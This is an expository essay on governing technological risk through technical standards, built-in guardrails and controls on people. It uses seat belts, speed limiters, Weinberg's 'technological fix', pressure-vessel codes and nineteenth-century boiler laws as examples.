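# Technical standards and built-in guardrails as ways to govern the risks of technology

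## Standards, guardrails and controls on people

Governments, companies and professional bodies can reduce the harm from a dangerous technology by changing the technology, through specifications for its makers or built-in limits, or by changing what people do with it, through training, licences, surveillance and punishment. Boilers, cars, nuclear material and genetically engineered organisms have all come under a mix of both, and legislators now face the same choice over advanced artificial intelligence.

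For centuries, people blamed injuries on fate or carelessness, so the main strategies for prevention were "prayer and human improvement", according to a history of the field by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. Industrial machinery made it easier to see the physical causes of injury and the possibility of changing the machine.

### The basic terms

A technical standard is a written specification for a product, process or organisation, precise enough for someone to check whether it is met. It may specify how to build a product, how the product must perform, or how to run the organisation behind it. Usage varies on whether standards are binding. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), part of the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, requires consensus and the approval of a recognised body, but does not mention whether compliance is compulsory.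 ANSI (2022), a handbook from the American National Standards Institute, explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade uses "standard" only for voluntary specifications and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations". American car-safety law, however, uses "standard" for rules that every carmaker must obey. The broad sense, covering both voluntary and mandatory specifications, is more useful because a voluntary specification often becomes compulsory when a law adopts it.

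A guardrail is a feature built into a technology that prevents, blocks or limits a dangerous state or use, whatever the user intends. In a household fuse, for example, a thin wire melts and breaks the circuit when the current rises too high, even if nobody in the house notices the fault or cares about it.

Controls on people work by changing or restricting human conduct. Training, licensing, monitoring and punishment all belong here.

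A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to a whole society or to humanity, either from one event, such as a nuclear war, or from many that add up, such as injuries. William Haddon, a public-health physician who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, noted in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) that injuries killed more Americans between infancy and middle age than anything else did. He thought the same ten strategies covered every environmental hazard, from the spacing of crib slats to the production of plutonium. That may be right as a way of listing options, but it doesn't mean the same level of reliability is enough for every hazard. A safety device that fails one time in a hundred would be a great success on the roads but far too unreliable for a missile silo.

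### Three kinds of control on one car

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* governs how makers build cars. It sets requirements in terms of the forces and accelerations that instruments record on dummies in test crashes, which are close to what kills people in real ones. Science Serving Society's *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Devices When Used* (1991), a chapter from a book by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, describes what happens to an unbelted driver when a car hits a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour. The car crumples and slows while the driver keeps moving at nearly 30. About 120 milliseconds after the impact, when the passenger compartment has almost stopped, the driver's head or chest hits the steering wheel or the instrument panel. A belt or an air bag spreads the same change of speed over a longer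 time, which lowers the peak force on the body. The standard leaves much of the design to the engineers, although it also prescribes some equipment.

A speed limiter is a guardrail that Virginia judges have been able to order since 1 July 2026 for drivers convicted of reckless driving. They must order one for anyone convicted of driving above 100 miles per hour. *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026) describes a unit beside the steering wheel that locates the car by GPS, looks up the local speed limit and holds the car to it. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that an override lets the driver go 5 miles per hour over the limit for 30 seconds, twice per trip. The device can stop the car from accelerating but cannot brake it, and some users report that GPS drift has placed them on a different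 road with a different limit.

Licences and fines are controls on people. British drivers must pass a test before they may drive alone, and the minimum penalty for speeding is a £100 fine and three penalty points, according to the government's guidance on *Speeding penalties*. Drivers who collect 12 points within three years may lose their licence. New drivers lose theirs if they collect six within two years of passing their test.

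These measures depend on different conditions. A fine works only if a camera or police officer catches the driver and the driver minds being caught. The speed limiter needs a good GPS signal and an accurate map. A car body that passes the crash test works without any action by the driver, but it doesn't prevent the crash.

### Persuading, requiring and protecting

Injury researchers sort the same measures by how much the person at risk has to do. *Prevention of Injury*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report *Injury in America*, lists three strategies: persuade people to protect themselves, require them to by law, or protect them automatically through the design of products and surroundings. For seat belts, these strategies correspond to a publicity campaign, a law with a penalty, and a belt that fastens automatically. The chapter concludes that legal requirements generally work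 better than persuasion, and that automatic protection works best.

Its main reason was that the people at highest risk are the hardest to influence, by advice or by law. Teenagers wore seat belts much less than adults did, with or without a belt law. Drivers who had lost their licences were more likely than the average licensed driver to be in a fatal crash, so many had evidently kept driving. Intensive efforts at a clinic for babies failed to stop mothers from leaving knives and matches within a small child's reach.

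The committee also drew on research on health behaviour, which found that the more effort a precaution takes, the fewer people adopt it. Preventing child poisoning is an example. The committee judged that the surest way to prevent deaths was for the maker to put less than a toxic dose in each container, which requires nothing of parent or child. Childproof caps greatly reduced fatal poisonings, but parents sometimes leave the cap off. Telling parents to lock the cabinet after each use worked least well.

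Some of the committee's evidence complicates the ranking. Only about half of motorcyclists wore helmets voluntarily, but almost all wore them where the law required it, so a legal requirement can be nearly as effective as automatic protection when police can easily see who is disobeying. A school programme had reduced injuries to child pedestrians. Persuasion also ranks low partly because evidence is missing, since organisers had typically launched campaigns, some of them large and costly, without knowing whether they worked. This lack of evidence is a better reason to test campaigns than to conclude that they all fail.

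Haddon had supplied the terms for this in the early 1960s. He called a measure active if it takes much action by the individual and passive if it takes none, with the two as ends of a scale. A seat belt that the driver has to fasten is active protection, while an air bag is passive. The terms don't refer to whether the device itself moves. He advised giving proven passive measures much higher priority, because public-health agencies had consistently found them more effective than measures that need the public's continued cooperation.

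A safety device can lose much of its effect when people must choose to use it. Science Serving Society distinguishes a device's effectiveness when used, which is the percentage reduction in injuries if everyone goes from not using it to using it, from its field effectiveness, which accounts for how many people use it. Suppose a belt prevents 40 per cent of deaths among those who wear it, and half of all drivers wear it. If wearers and non-wearers run the same risk, the belt prevents 20 per cent of deaths overall. But belt wearers are also more careful drivers. If, without belts, non-wearers would die at twice the rate of wearers, the belt prevents only about 13 per cent of deaths, because the drivers most at risk don't wear it. The National Academies committee found that belt laws typically reduced deaths by less than the known effectiveness of belts would predict, and that in several countries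 the people not wearing belts were teenagers and drunk drivers.

### Borderline cases

The ordinary seat belt does not fit neatly into one category. It is a piece of engineering that a standard requires in cars, but it protects only people who fasten it. Most of its benefit therefore depends on habit, and on the laws and fines that build the habit. Under the definitions above, the belt is not a guardrail, because it relies on a control on people to get them to wear it.

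Carmakers once sold cars with automatic seat belts. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, from the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes one that crosses the rider's chest as the rider gets in. The belt protects riders who do nothing, but those who dislike it can disconnect it. A "passive" device works without any action by the user, but it may not stop a user who objects from disabling it.

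Speed limiters differ on the same point, even when they share a name. Virginia's "intelligent speed assistance" restrains the car. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) also requires "intelligent speed assistance", but the driver must be able to switch the system off, and it must not affect the driver's ability to exceed the limit. It comes back on each time the driver starts the car. This version only warns the driver, so it works by persuasion. The emergency braking that the same regulation requires is an intermediate case. The driver can override it or go through a sequence of steps to turn it off, but the car brakes if the driver does nothing, so it protects against inattention much better than against deliberate acts.

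A standard can require a guardrail, but either can exist without the other. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), since 7 July 2026 all new cars and vans in the EU must have emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists. Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020) announced a guardrail that no standard required, a cap on the top speed of every new Volvo. The company described the cap as going beyond regulation and acknowledged that some observers questioned whether a carmaker had the right to impose it.

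The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* combines a standard, a guardrail and controls on people. The standard is a list of requirements against which a state commission certifies the devices, and the guardrail is the device itself, which limits the car's speed. The driver holds a restricted licence and may not drive any car without a working limiter, and tampering is a crime. The device also keeps an electronic log, which the commission must be able to receive within 24 hours of its collection, so it monitors the driver as well. Without the controls on people, drivers could easily evade the limiter by unplugging it or borrowing a car. Hurd reports that one participant has already got into trouble for tampering.

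One objection to separating controls on technology from controls on people is that only people can follow rules. The EU regulation places its duties on manufacturers, and people at each company must carry them out or it may lose the right to sell. "Controlling the technology" is thus shorthand for controlling the people who make it. The objection is sound, but there are still fewer makers to control than users. Haddon complained that public debate dwelt on the duties of the individual driver and neglected the "small number of key individuals" in business and government whose decisions shape every car. In June 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reported that the Swedish transport authority had urged the EU to reject Tesla's driver-assistance software unless the company removed its ability to exceed speed limits. If Tesla complied, the change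 would apply to every car running the approved version. By comparison, Virginia's courts, working one conviction at a time, had put limiters in the cars of about 100 drivers by November.

### Ease and effect

Whether it is easier to control a technology than its users is a separate question from whether doing so reduces harm more. The first concerns how easily a measure can be adopted and kept in force, and the second concerns its effect once people have reacted to it. The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued for the "technological fix", a technical change that eases a social problem without changing anyone's motives, largely on the grounds that it was easier, while Haddon argued for passive protection on the grounds that it reduced harm more.

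The answers can differ because the feature that makes a measure effective may also provoke resistance to it. Protection that works without the user's consent usually takes money or freedom from somebody, and if the burden falls on a few large companies, they have the motive and the means to fight it. When Haddon wrote in 1980, American carmakers had spent more than 12 years fighting a requirement for automatic crash protection in Congress, the courts and regulatory agencies, arguing that responsibility lay with the individual. An earlier paper, *Passive vs. Active = Life vs. Death* (1975), charged that manufacturers too often used active devices to meet standards that left them a choice. By Haddon's measure, automatic protection was the better approach, but it was very hard to get. Publicity campaigns were easy to launch, but their value was often unknown.

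Legislators and companies have traded strictness against coverage in speed limiters. The European system has been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024, but the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* stresses that the driver stays in control and can easily override it. Virginia's much stricter device passed the legislature by a broad bipartisan margin, but it applies only to people already convicted in court. Volvo's cap covers every buyer, but at 180 kilometres per hour it is well above the legal limit on almost every road. None of the three puts a binding limiter set to the legal limit in every car.

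Political approval of a safety standard doesn't guarantee that it will work as intended. By 2000 air bags were standard equipment in American cars, but they were seriously injuring people, particularly small women and young children. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a rule from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, therefore required a redesign.

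## The argument for changing the technology instead of the people

Alvin Weinberg made the best-known case for solving social problems with technology while he was director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of the US government's main centres of nuclear research. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked how far technological fixes could replace "social engineering", by which he meant using law, education, organisation and moral appeal to change what people want and do.

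He reasoned that a social problem exists because many people behave in harmful ways, and that changing so many people's behavior is slow and uncertain. A technical solution requires far fewer decisions and works with people's existing motives. Engineers can also tell fairly easily whether it is feasible and whether it has worked. He therefore urged the government to have its laboratories work on problems that seemed purely social.

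### Where the term came from

The idea is older than the term "technological fix". *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces it to Howard Scott, who led a movement of American "technocrats" between the world wars. Scott liked to tell a story about streetcar passengers who kept falling from crowded running boards. In the story, laws, policing and public education did little good, but engineers solved the problem by building cars without platforms.

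Weinberg came to the idea after a week of rioting in Watts, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, set off in August 1965 by harsh police treatment of a Black motorist. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, describes how Weinberg wrote to an adviser of President Johnson two days after the riots ended. He suggested that the government air-condition slum housing, because riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. He later put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. That autumn he was writing about the "Cheap Technological Fix". He admitted that air conditioning was a superficial and possibly heartless fix, but thought it might work.

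The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader made Weinberg take the idea more seriously. In his essay, Weinberg credits Nader with observing that a safer car, even counting the work of getting the industry to adopt it, would reduce deaths faster and probably more surely than a campaign to teach careful driving. Weinberg admitted in a letter to Nader that he had first given the talk partly in jest, but said the reasoning about car safety had since persuaded him that technology could replace much more social engineering than he had suggested. Nader replied that such fixes had been around for years, and listed the automatic railway coupler, the stair rail and the machine guard.

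Seven periodicals printed the essay within about a year. In the encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix*, Newberry notes that critics now often use the term as an insult for technology that hides the symptoms of a problem without addressing its causes.

### How many people have to decide

Weinberg's model of a technical project was the atomic bomb. He argued that organising the work was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue it. *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966), an earlier version of the talk, added that each scientist had to choose whether to join, but did not have to choose again before every experiment. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of people multiplied by how often each must decide.

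Making cars safer takes far fewer decisions than changing how people drive. Suppose a country has 100 million drivers who each make two trips a day, and four companies that make nearly all the cars. A campaign to get drivers to fasten their seat belts then depends on 200 million decisions a day, or 73 billion a year. If each company sells ten models, building a protective feature into all of them takes 40 design decisions, which stand until the companies redesign the cars.

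This count is somewhat unfair to the campaign. Drivers who form a habit no longer decide each time, so the campaign needs to instill 100 million habits. The new design also reaches the roads slowly, because if cars last 15 years, only about one in 15 has the feature after the first year. And Nader compared the design change with a teaching campaign, which is a weak alternative. A law requiring seat belt use starts with one vote in the legislature, just as a rule for carmakers does, but then millions of drivers must obey it every day and the police must catch those who don't.

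Having few decision-makers doesn't help much if they are powerful and unwilling, as American carmakers were over automatic crash protection. A campaign that persuades only a tenth of drivers still protects that tenth, but a company that refuses leaves all its customers unprotected. Weinberg (1978), in *Beyond the Technological Fix*, came close to this point when he observed that energy supply involves "far fewer, but more powerful actors" than energy demand. He had already met the problem in the late 1960s, when he promoted vast nuclear complexes that would desalinate seawater, make fertiliser and power industry in dry regions. The Johnson administration did not pursue the plan, which was enough to stop it.

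Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* argues that because a few people usually develop a fix, those who will live with it should have a say well before the work is complete. That seems right, but it weakens Weinberg's argument. The fix was attractive because it required so few decisions, and consulting more people adds to them.

### Whether success is easy to see

In an early talk, Weinberg gave examples of technological projects whose success or failure nobody could dispute. A hydrogen bomb either goes off or doesn't, and a Saturn V rocket either reaches orbit or blows up on the launch pad. Even the abandoned nuclear-powered aeroplane had a clear outcome, although it cost about a billion dollars to find out that the project was too difficult. By contrast, he asked how anyone knows when the air is clean enough or when a city no longer needs renewing.

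These tests show whether a device works, not whether it solves the social problem. A bomb test, for example, cannot show that bombs prevent war. Newberry gives another example, software that stops employees from using office computers for private business. The software may succeed at this, but the employer wanted more work done, and employees can waste time in other ways.

Success is easy to judge only when people agree on the goal, and often they don't. Weinberg discussed water shortages in places such as California, where social engineers wanted people to waste less. He asked what right experts had to deny Americans green lawns, clean cars and swimming pools if engineers could supply more water. A desalination plant that produced plenty of water might therefore meet his goal but not theirs. The same difficulty arose with the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit that the United States adopted in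 the 1970s to save oil. In 1978 Weinberg argued that more efficient cars would save the oil without taking up drivers' time, but he acknowledged that the limit had probably saved 10,000 lives a year, so someone who cared most about deaths would prefer it.

Weinberg also thought that a neat technical solution helps people notice a problem. He doubted that Americans would have worried so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it. He meant this as a point in technology's favour, but it suggests that engineers with a solution in hand may choose the problem to suit it. Johnston reports a related objection from the 1970s by the philosopher Arne Naess, who held that technical fixes look reasonable largely because their supporters have framed the problem narrowly.

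### Taking people as they are

In Weinberg's view, a technological fix accepts human failings and works around them or makes use of them. If people insist on driving drunk, engineers can build cars that help them survive a severe crash, though this does not protect the pedestrians they hit. His best example was the intrauterine device, or IUD, a contraceptive that a doctor or nurse places in the womb. A woman has to decide on an IUD only once, while the pill requires motivation every day, and a brief lapse can lead to pregnancy even after months of careful use.

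But a technological fix doesn't change people's motives, and those motives can undermine it. Weinberg also recommended cigarette filters, which he considered plainly easier than persuading smokers to quit. Smokers still wanted nicotine, so many drew harder on filtered, low-tar cigarettes or smoked more of them, and they gained little or no protection.

Other critics objected that treating symptoms lets everyone ignore the causes. Air conditioning in Watts, for example, would not have addressed racism or poverty. In 1968 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni defended what he called technological shortcuts. As Newberry recounts, he argued that society often has to choose between treating symptoms and treating nothing. When critics of better street lighting claimed that criminals would simply go elsewhere, Etzioni answered that nobody knew where they went, and that crime on the lit streets had at least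 fallen. This is a good answer to people who insist on a complete cure, but it gives no reason to expect any particular shortcut to work.

*Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (Etzioni and Remp, 1973) evaluated methadone for heroin addiction, the drug Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety, and gun control. All four still rely heavily on people. Drinkers have to keep taking Antabuse, which makes them sick if they drink alcohol, and the breath analyser is useful only after a police officer has stopped the driver.

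Weinberg admitted that putting a fix in place also takes political and social action. He acknowledged that the IUD dealt with only part of the problem where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner who had promoted similar ideas a decade earlier, thought Weinberg's nuclear complexes neglected these political and social matters. According to Johnston, Meier called earlier such schemes "dismal failures" because they had not dealt with settlement, laws, customs, education and management.

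### What Weinberg conceded

Weinberg raised several of these objections himself. He wrote that fixes tend to be incomplete and "metastable", and to replace one social problem with another. In physics, a metastable state survives small disturbances but collapses under larger ones. His main example was the peace that the hydrogen bomb had imposed. That peace was fragile in the short term because an aggressor still had a large advantage, and in the long term because of the gap between rich and poor nations. He proposed addressing both weaknesses with more technology, namely civil defence and cheap nuclear energy.

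He nevertheless agreed with his critics that technology will never replace social engineering. Ending racial segregation, for example, had required a Supreme Court decision. He argued that technology could give reformers more options and, above all, more time for peaceful change. This is a much weaker claim than the essay's title suggests, and easier to defend. But the extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and a fix that relieves the symptoms may also reduce the pressure to act.

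By 1978 he was describing a "band-aid society", in which each fix creates new problems that need further fixes. He insisted that social reforms have harmful side effects too, and cited the suffering that followed Marxist revolutions. His discussion of nuclear power shows how a fix can be good enough at one scale and inadequate at another. He used an estimate that each reactor has a 5 in 100,000 chance of a meltdown per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have about one meltdown every 200 years, which he thought acceptable, but 10,000 reactors would have one every two years.

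Engineers would therefore have to keep making reactors safer as their number grew. Weinberg thought that even this would not be enough, and called for permanent nuclear sites whose professional staff would be replaced generation after generation, as the people maintaining the Dutch dikes had been for about a thousand years. He had first recommended nuclear energy as a way to avoid changing society, but his plan now required society to maintain an institution for centuries.

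### What became of his examples

In 1993 Weinberg credited the hydrogen bomb with the Cold War ending without a nuclear war, but the evidence for this is weak. Even with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war every year, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 40 years without one. Deterrence may well have helped, but so may diplomacy and luck. Several more countries, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, have acquired nuclear weapons since 1993.

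The bomb is also an odd example of a technological fix, because it threatens leaders with death rather than physically preventing them from starting a war. That makes it closer to a punishment than to a guardrail, and it works only if leaders respond rationally. Yet Weinberg's case against social engineering was that people don't behave rationally. In 1985 he suggested that future nuclear wars could be avoided only if Hiroshima became a "profoundly mystical event" in the public mind, which is social engineering by his own definition.

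Weinberg predicted in 1966 that huge nuclear desalination plants would appear on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years. He reasoned from physics that extracting a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours of work, which would cost about half a cent at the price he expected from very large reactors. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents for the same amount of water, which seemed to leave plenty of room for the cost of the plant. But the physics gave only a lower limit on the cost, and nobody built the plant that he expected Los Angeles to have first. The Soviet Union, Japan and India built small nuclear desalination plants, while Israel and the Gulf states came to rely on desalination mostly without reactors. Weinberg was right that the sea could supply cities, but he misjudged how feasible the nuclear plants were, even though reactors were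 his own field.

India's government was supplying 5 million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. India still has more than 20 million births a year, although its population has nearly tripled. Women now have about two children on average, compared with nearly six in the 1960s, but sterilisation became the main method of contraception, not the IUD. Sterilisation fits Weinberg's reasoning even better, since it takes one decision and no motivation afterwards. That also makes it easier to impose, and during the state of emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indian officials forced or pressured large numbers of people into it.

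### Vaccines and reading lessons

In the journal *Nature* in December 2008, Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging in advance which problems a technological fix can solve. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they based the rules on a contrast between preventing disease and teaching children to read. Researchers have put great effort into both. Vaccines have brought enormous progress, but no method of teaching reading has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that results had improved, even over a century.

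Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. The results of a method for teaching reading depend much more on the teacher, the child and the school.

The second is that people must be able to assess the effects by fairly unambiguous criteria. When the benefit is clear, doctors, parents, schools, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate without agreeing on much else. Sarewitz and Nelson recognised that vaccines have always had opponents, but thought vaccination had progressed anyway because it clearly worked. The large measles outbreaks in the United States in 2025, mostly among unvaccinated people, suggest that clear evidence is less decisive than they hoped.

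The third is that research helps most when it improves an existing standardised technical core. The first vaccine came from trial and error and folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, and researchers have had something definite to improve ever since. Without such a core, people have to apply what they know through training, incentives, organisations and policy, which makes progress much harder.

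The rules are useful but not infallible. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a body of theory to guide him or a standard design to improve. The paper suggests using the rules to screen proposals, with experts scoring each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. The combined score must rise with each separate score and be zero if any of them is zero, and multiplying the three scores meets both conditions. A technology that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then gets about 0.08, whereas an average of 0.63 would hide its weakness. However, this method would probably have screened out Volta's battery.

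The way Sarewitz and Nelson applied their rules to climate change is another reason for caution. According to *Three rules for technological fixes*, a blog post about their article, they favoured research on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Removing the gas acts directly on the cause of warming, but since 2008 solar and wind power have become cheap and widespread, while air capture still removes only a minute share of emissions. Solar panels produce electricity that people want to buy, whereas someone has to be made to pay for air capture, and the rules don't cover who will pay.

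### A test for standards and guardrails

Sarewitz and Nelson wanted to know where research would produce results. With small changes, their rules can also serve as questions to ask about a proposed standard or guardrail. The fourth question below comes from the objections to Weinberg.

1. Does the feature itself interrupt the events that lead to harm, or does it depend on somebody behaving well afterwards?
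2. Could people who disagree about the policy still agree on whether the harm had fallen?
3. Is there a working version that performs in much the same way wherever people install it?
4. Who has to agree to install it and maintain it, and what do they lose by doing so?

| Proposal | Interrupts the harm? | Agreed measure? | Consistent working version? | Who must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streetcars without platforms | Yes | Yes, the number of falls | Yes | Streetcar companies, which pay for new cars |
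| Childhood vaccines | Yes | Yes, cases of the disease | Yes | Parents and health services |
| Speed limiters for convicted drivers | Partly; they cannot brake the car | Partly; speed is easier to measure than crashes prevented | Partly; GPS and maps can be wrong | Legislators and judges, with drivers who may resist |
| Air conditioning to prevent riots | No; heat is at most one cause | No; riots are rare and their causes disputed | Yes | Government and landlords |
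| Hydrogen bombs to prevent war | No; they work through fear | No; peace has many possible causes | Yes | Governments on both sides |

Reliable technology isn't enough to solve a social problem. Air conditioners work well in any city, but cooling a room may have little to do with whether people riot. A legislature could therefore write an excellent standard for air conditioners and still have no policy for dealing with riots.

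A partial answer is often more useful than a yes or no because it shows where the technology still needs a control on people, as Virginia's speed limiters need the restricted licence.

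## Kinds of technical standard and how each can fail

A legislature that wants a technology to be safer must specify what its makers have to do. A design standard specifies how a product must be built, such as with steel of a minimum thickness. A performance standard specifies the result a product must achieve in a test and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. A management-based standard requires an organisation to look for its own hazards, plan for them and keep records.

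Coglianese and Lazer (2003) argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that the choice among these kinds of standard depends largely on what the government can find out cheaply. If an agency can measure the harm, or something that closely tracks it, a performance standard usually costs least, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. If firms are much alike and their technology changes slowly, the agency can work out one good method and prescribe it. The case for a management-based standard is strongest when firms differ widely and nobody can measure the result well.

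The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that no two makers of fruit juice use the same ingredients, technique and building, so a single prescribed method would suit few of them. A laboratory can test the finished food for bacteria, but perishable food sometimes has to leave the plant before the results are ready.

Regulators therefore tend to use management-based standards for the problems they understand least. Coglianese and Lazer admit that if an agency can neither prescribe a method nor measure the result, it will also struggle to tell whether a firm is managing the hazard well.

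### One hazard under three rules

Suppose a steel tank holds gas or steam under pressure and may burst. A regulator could write any of these rules.

| Kind of standard | The rule | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The wall must have at least the thickness that a formula gives, in an approved steel | The thickness of the plate, the steelmaker's certificate and X-rays of the welds |
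| Performance | The finished tank must hold one and a half times its working pressure without leaking or bulging | The pressure gauge and the surface of the tank, while the maker pumps in water |
| Management-based | The owner must work out how the tank could burst, choose safeguards, train operators and keep records | The hazard analysis, the records, and whether operators do what the documents describe |

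The boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) contains a formula of this kind. For a cylinder, the minimum thickness is

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

where P is the pressure, R the inside radius, S the stress that the code allows for that steel, and E a score for the welds. Take a tank with a radius of 24 inches, a pressure of 150 pounds per square inch and a steel that may carry 20,000. If the maker X-rays every weld in full, E is 1 and the wall must be about 0.18 inches thick. If the maker X-rays none, E is 0.7 and the wall must be about 0.26 inches thick, so the extra steel makes up for not knowing how good the welds are.

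An inspector can check all this with a few instruments and some paperwork. But a tank with thick enough walls can still fail if its safety valve sticks or the owner fills it with something that corrodes the steel.

The pressure test catches errors in the calculation, the steel and the welding all at once, whatever caused them. Makers use water because it barely compresses, so a weak tank usually leaks or splits instead of exploding. However, they test the tank when it is cold and new, so the test reveals little about how it will withstand ten years of heat and rust.

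A management-based rule can cover the valve, the contents and the rust, because the owner knows how people use the tank. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted such a rule for plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Each firm must analyse what could go wrong with every process, write procedures for normal running and for emergencies, certify the procedures every year and audit compliance every three years. The inspector's job becomes much harder, because if the analysis doesn't mention a hazard, the inspector has to judge whether the hazard is absent or nobody thought of it.

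### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ASME is a professional society and cannot fine anyone, but its code became compulsory because legislators cited it. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of it by law. European law uses a softer version of this approach, in which a product that meets a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. When a statute cites a particular edition of a standard, later improvements are not legally binding until officials update the reference.

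Insurers can impose a standard without any law. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866 and, according to Design World, combined insurance with inspections to reduce failures. It had reason to be strict because it paid when the boilers it insured exploded. It wrote its own boiler standards in 1888, and the boilermakers' association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. That was 26 years before ASME published its code.

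Large buyers can do the same through their contracts. In 1999 Ford began requiring its suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for managing environmental effects. A supplier that refused could lose Ford's business, even though no government had ordered it to get certified.

Courts also give standards force through liability, since a maker who ignored a well-known standard will find it hard to prove that it took reasonable care. Meeting the standard is useful evidence of care, but often not a complete defence. In the 1932 American case *The T. J. Hooper*, the court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. The judge reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

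Liability deters only people with something to lose. An 1838 federal law treated a steamboat explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

### Steam boilers and the design standard

James Watt refused to build high-pressure steam engines because he expected them to explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built them anyway. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, tells this story in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

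Engineers first tried guardrails, fitting boilers with valves that released steam at a dangerous pressure and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions kept increasing. Leveson attributes this partly to engineers not yet understanding what happened inside a boiler, which left them guessing at what to prevent. They had also designed for careful, capable operators, but real operators had little training and could get more work out of the engine by overriding the safety devices.

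Congress's 1838 law required boat boilers to be inspected twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. An inspector's only pay for the work was $5 a visit from the boat's owner. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on explosions.

A second law, in 1852, was much more specific. It required iron plate stamped with its quality, an adequate water supply to the boiler, and a safety valve locked in a case so the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors, now paid by the government, had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers and pilots. The law therefore combined a design standard, a performance test, a guardrail and controls on people.

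Langlois and colleagues estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers and used this to calculate yearly explosion rates. These averaged about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–1829, 8 in 1848–1852 and 2 in 1853–1860. Travel had therefore become much safer before the effective law existed.

Several other things had changed. A new pump kept water flowing to the boiler while the boat stood at the dock, where most explosions had happened. Glass gauges let the crew see the water level, and wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron at the ends of boilers. The government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study explosions by blowing up test boilers, and a summary of that work reached a wide audience in 1849. Ownership had also become more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to supervise their crews.

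To separate the law's effect from the existing trend, Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier pattern forward. They estimated that without the law there would have been about 6 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853–1860, compared with the 2 that occurred. That suggests the law prevented more than half of them, although the estimate would also include the effects of any other change around 1852. The gap had narrowed by 1860, so the law may have brought forward some improvements that were coming anyway. Disasters still happened after the law passed. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than a thousand people died, which ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* calls the worst maritime disaster in American history.

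The law did not cover boilers on land. In 1880 alone, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to insurance records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions. Britain enforced high standards earlier, and by 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year there, compared with 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population.

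In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, the state then set up a five-man board to write boiler rules and published them in 1908. Other states wrote their own rules, and a boiler sold across state lines needed a stamp for each state. One campaigner for uniform laws reported seeing a boiler with 22 stamps.

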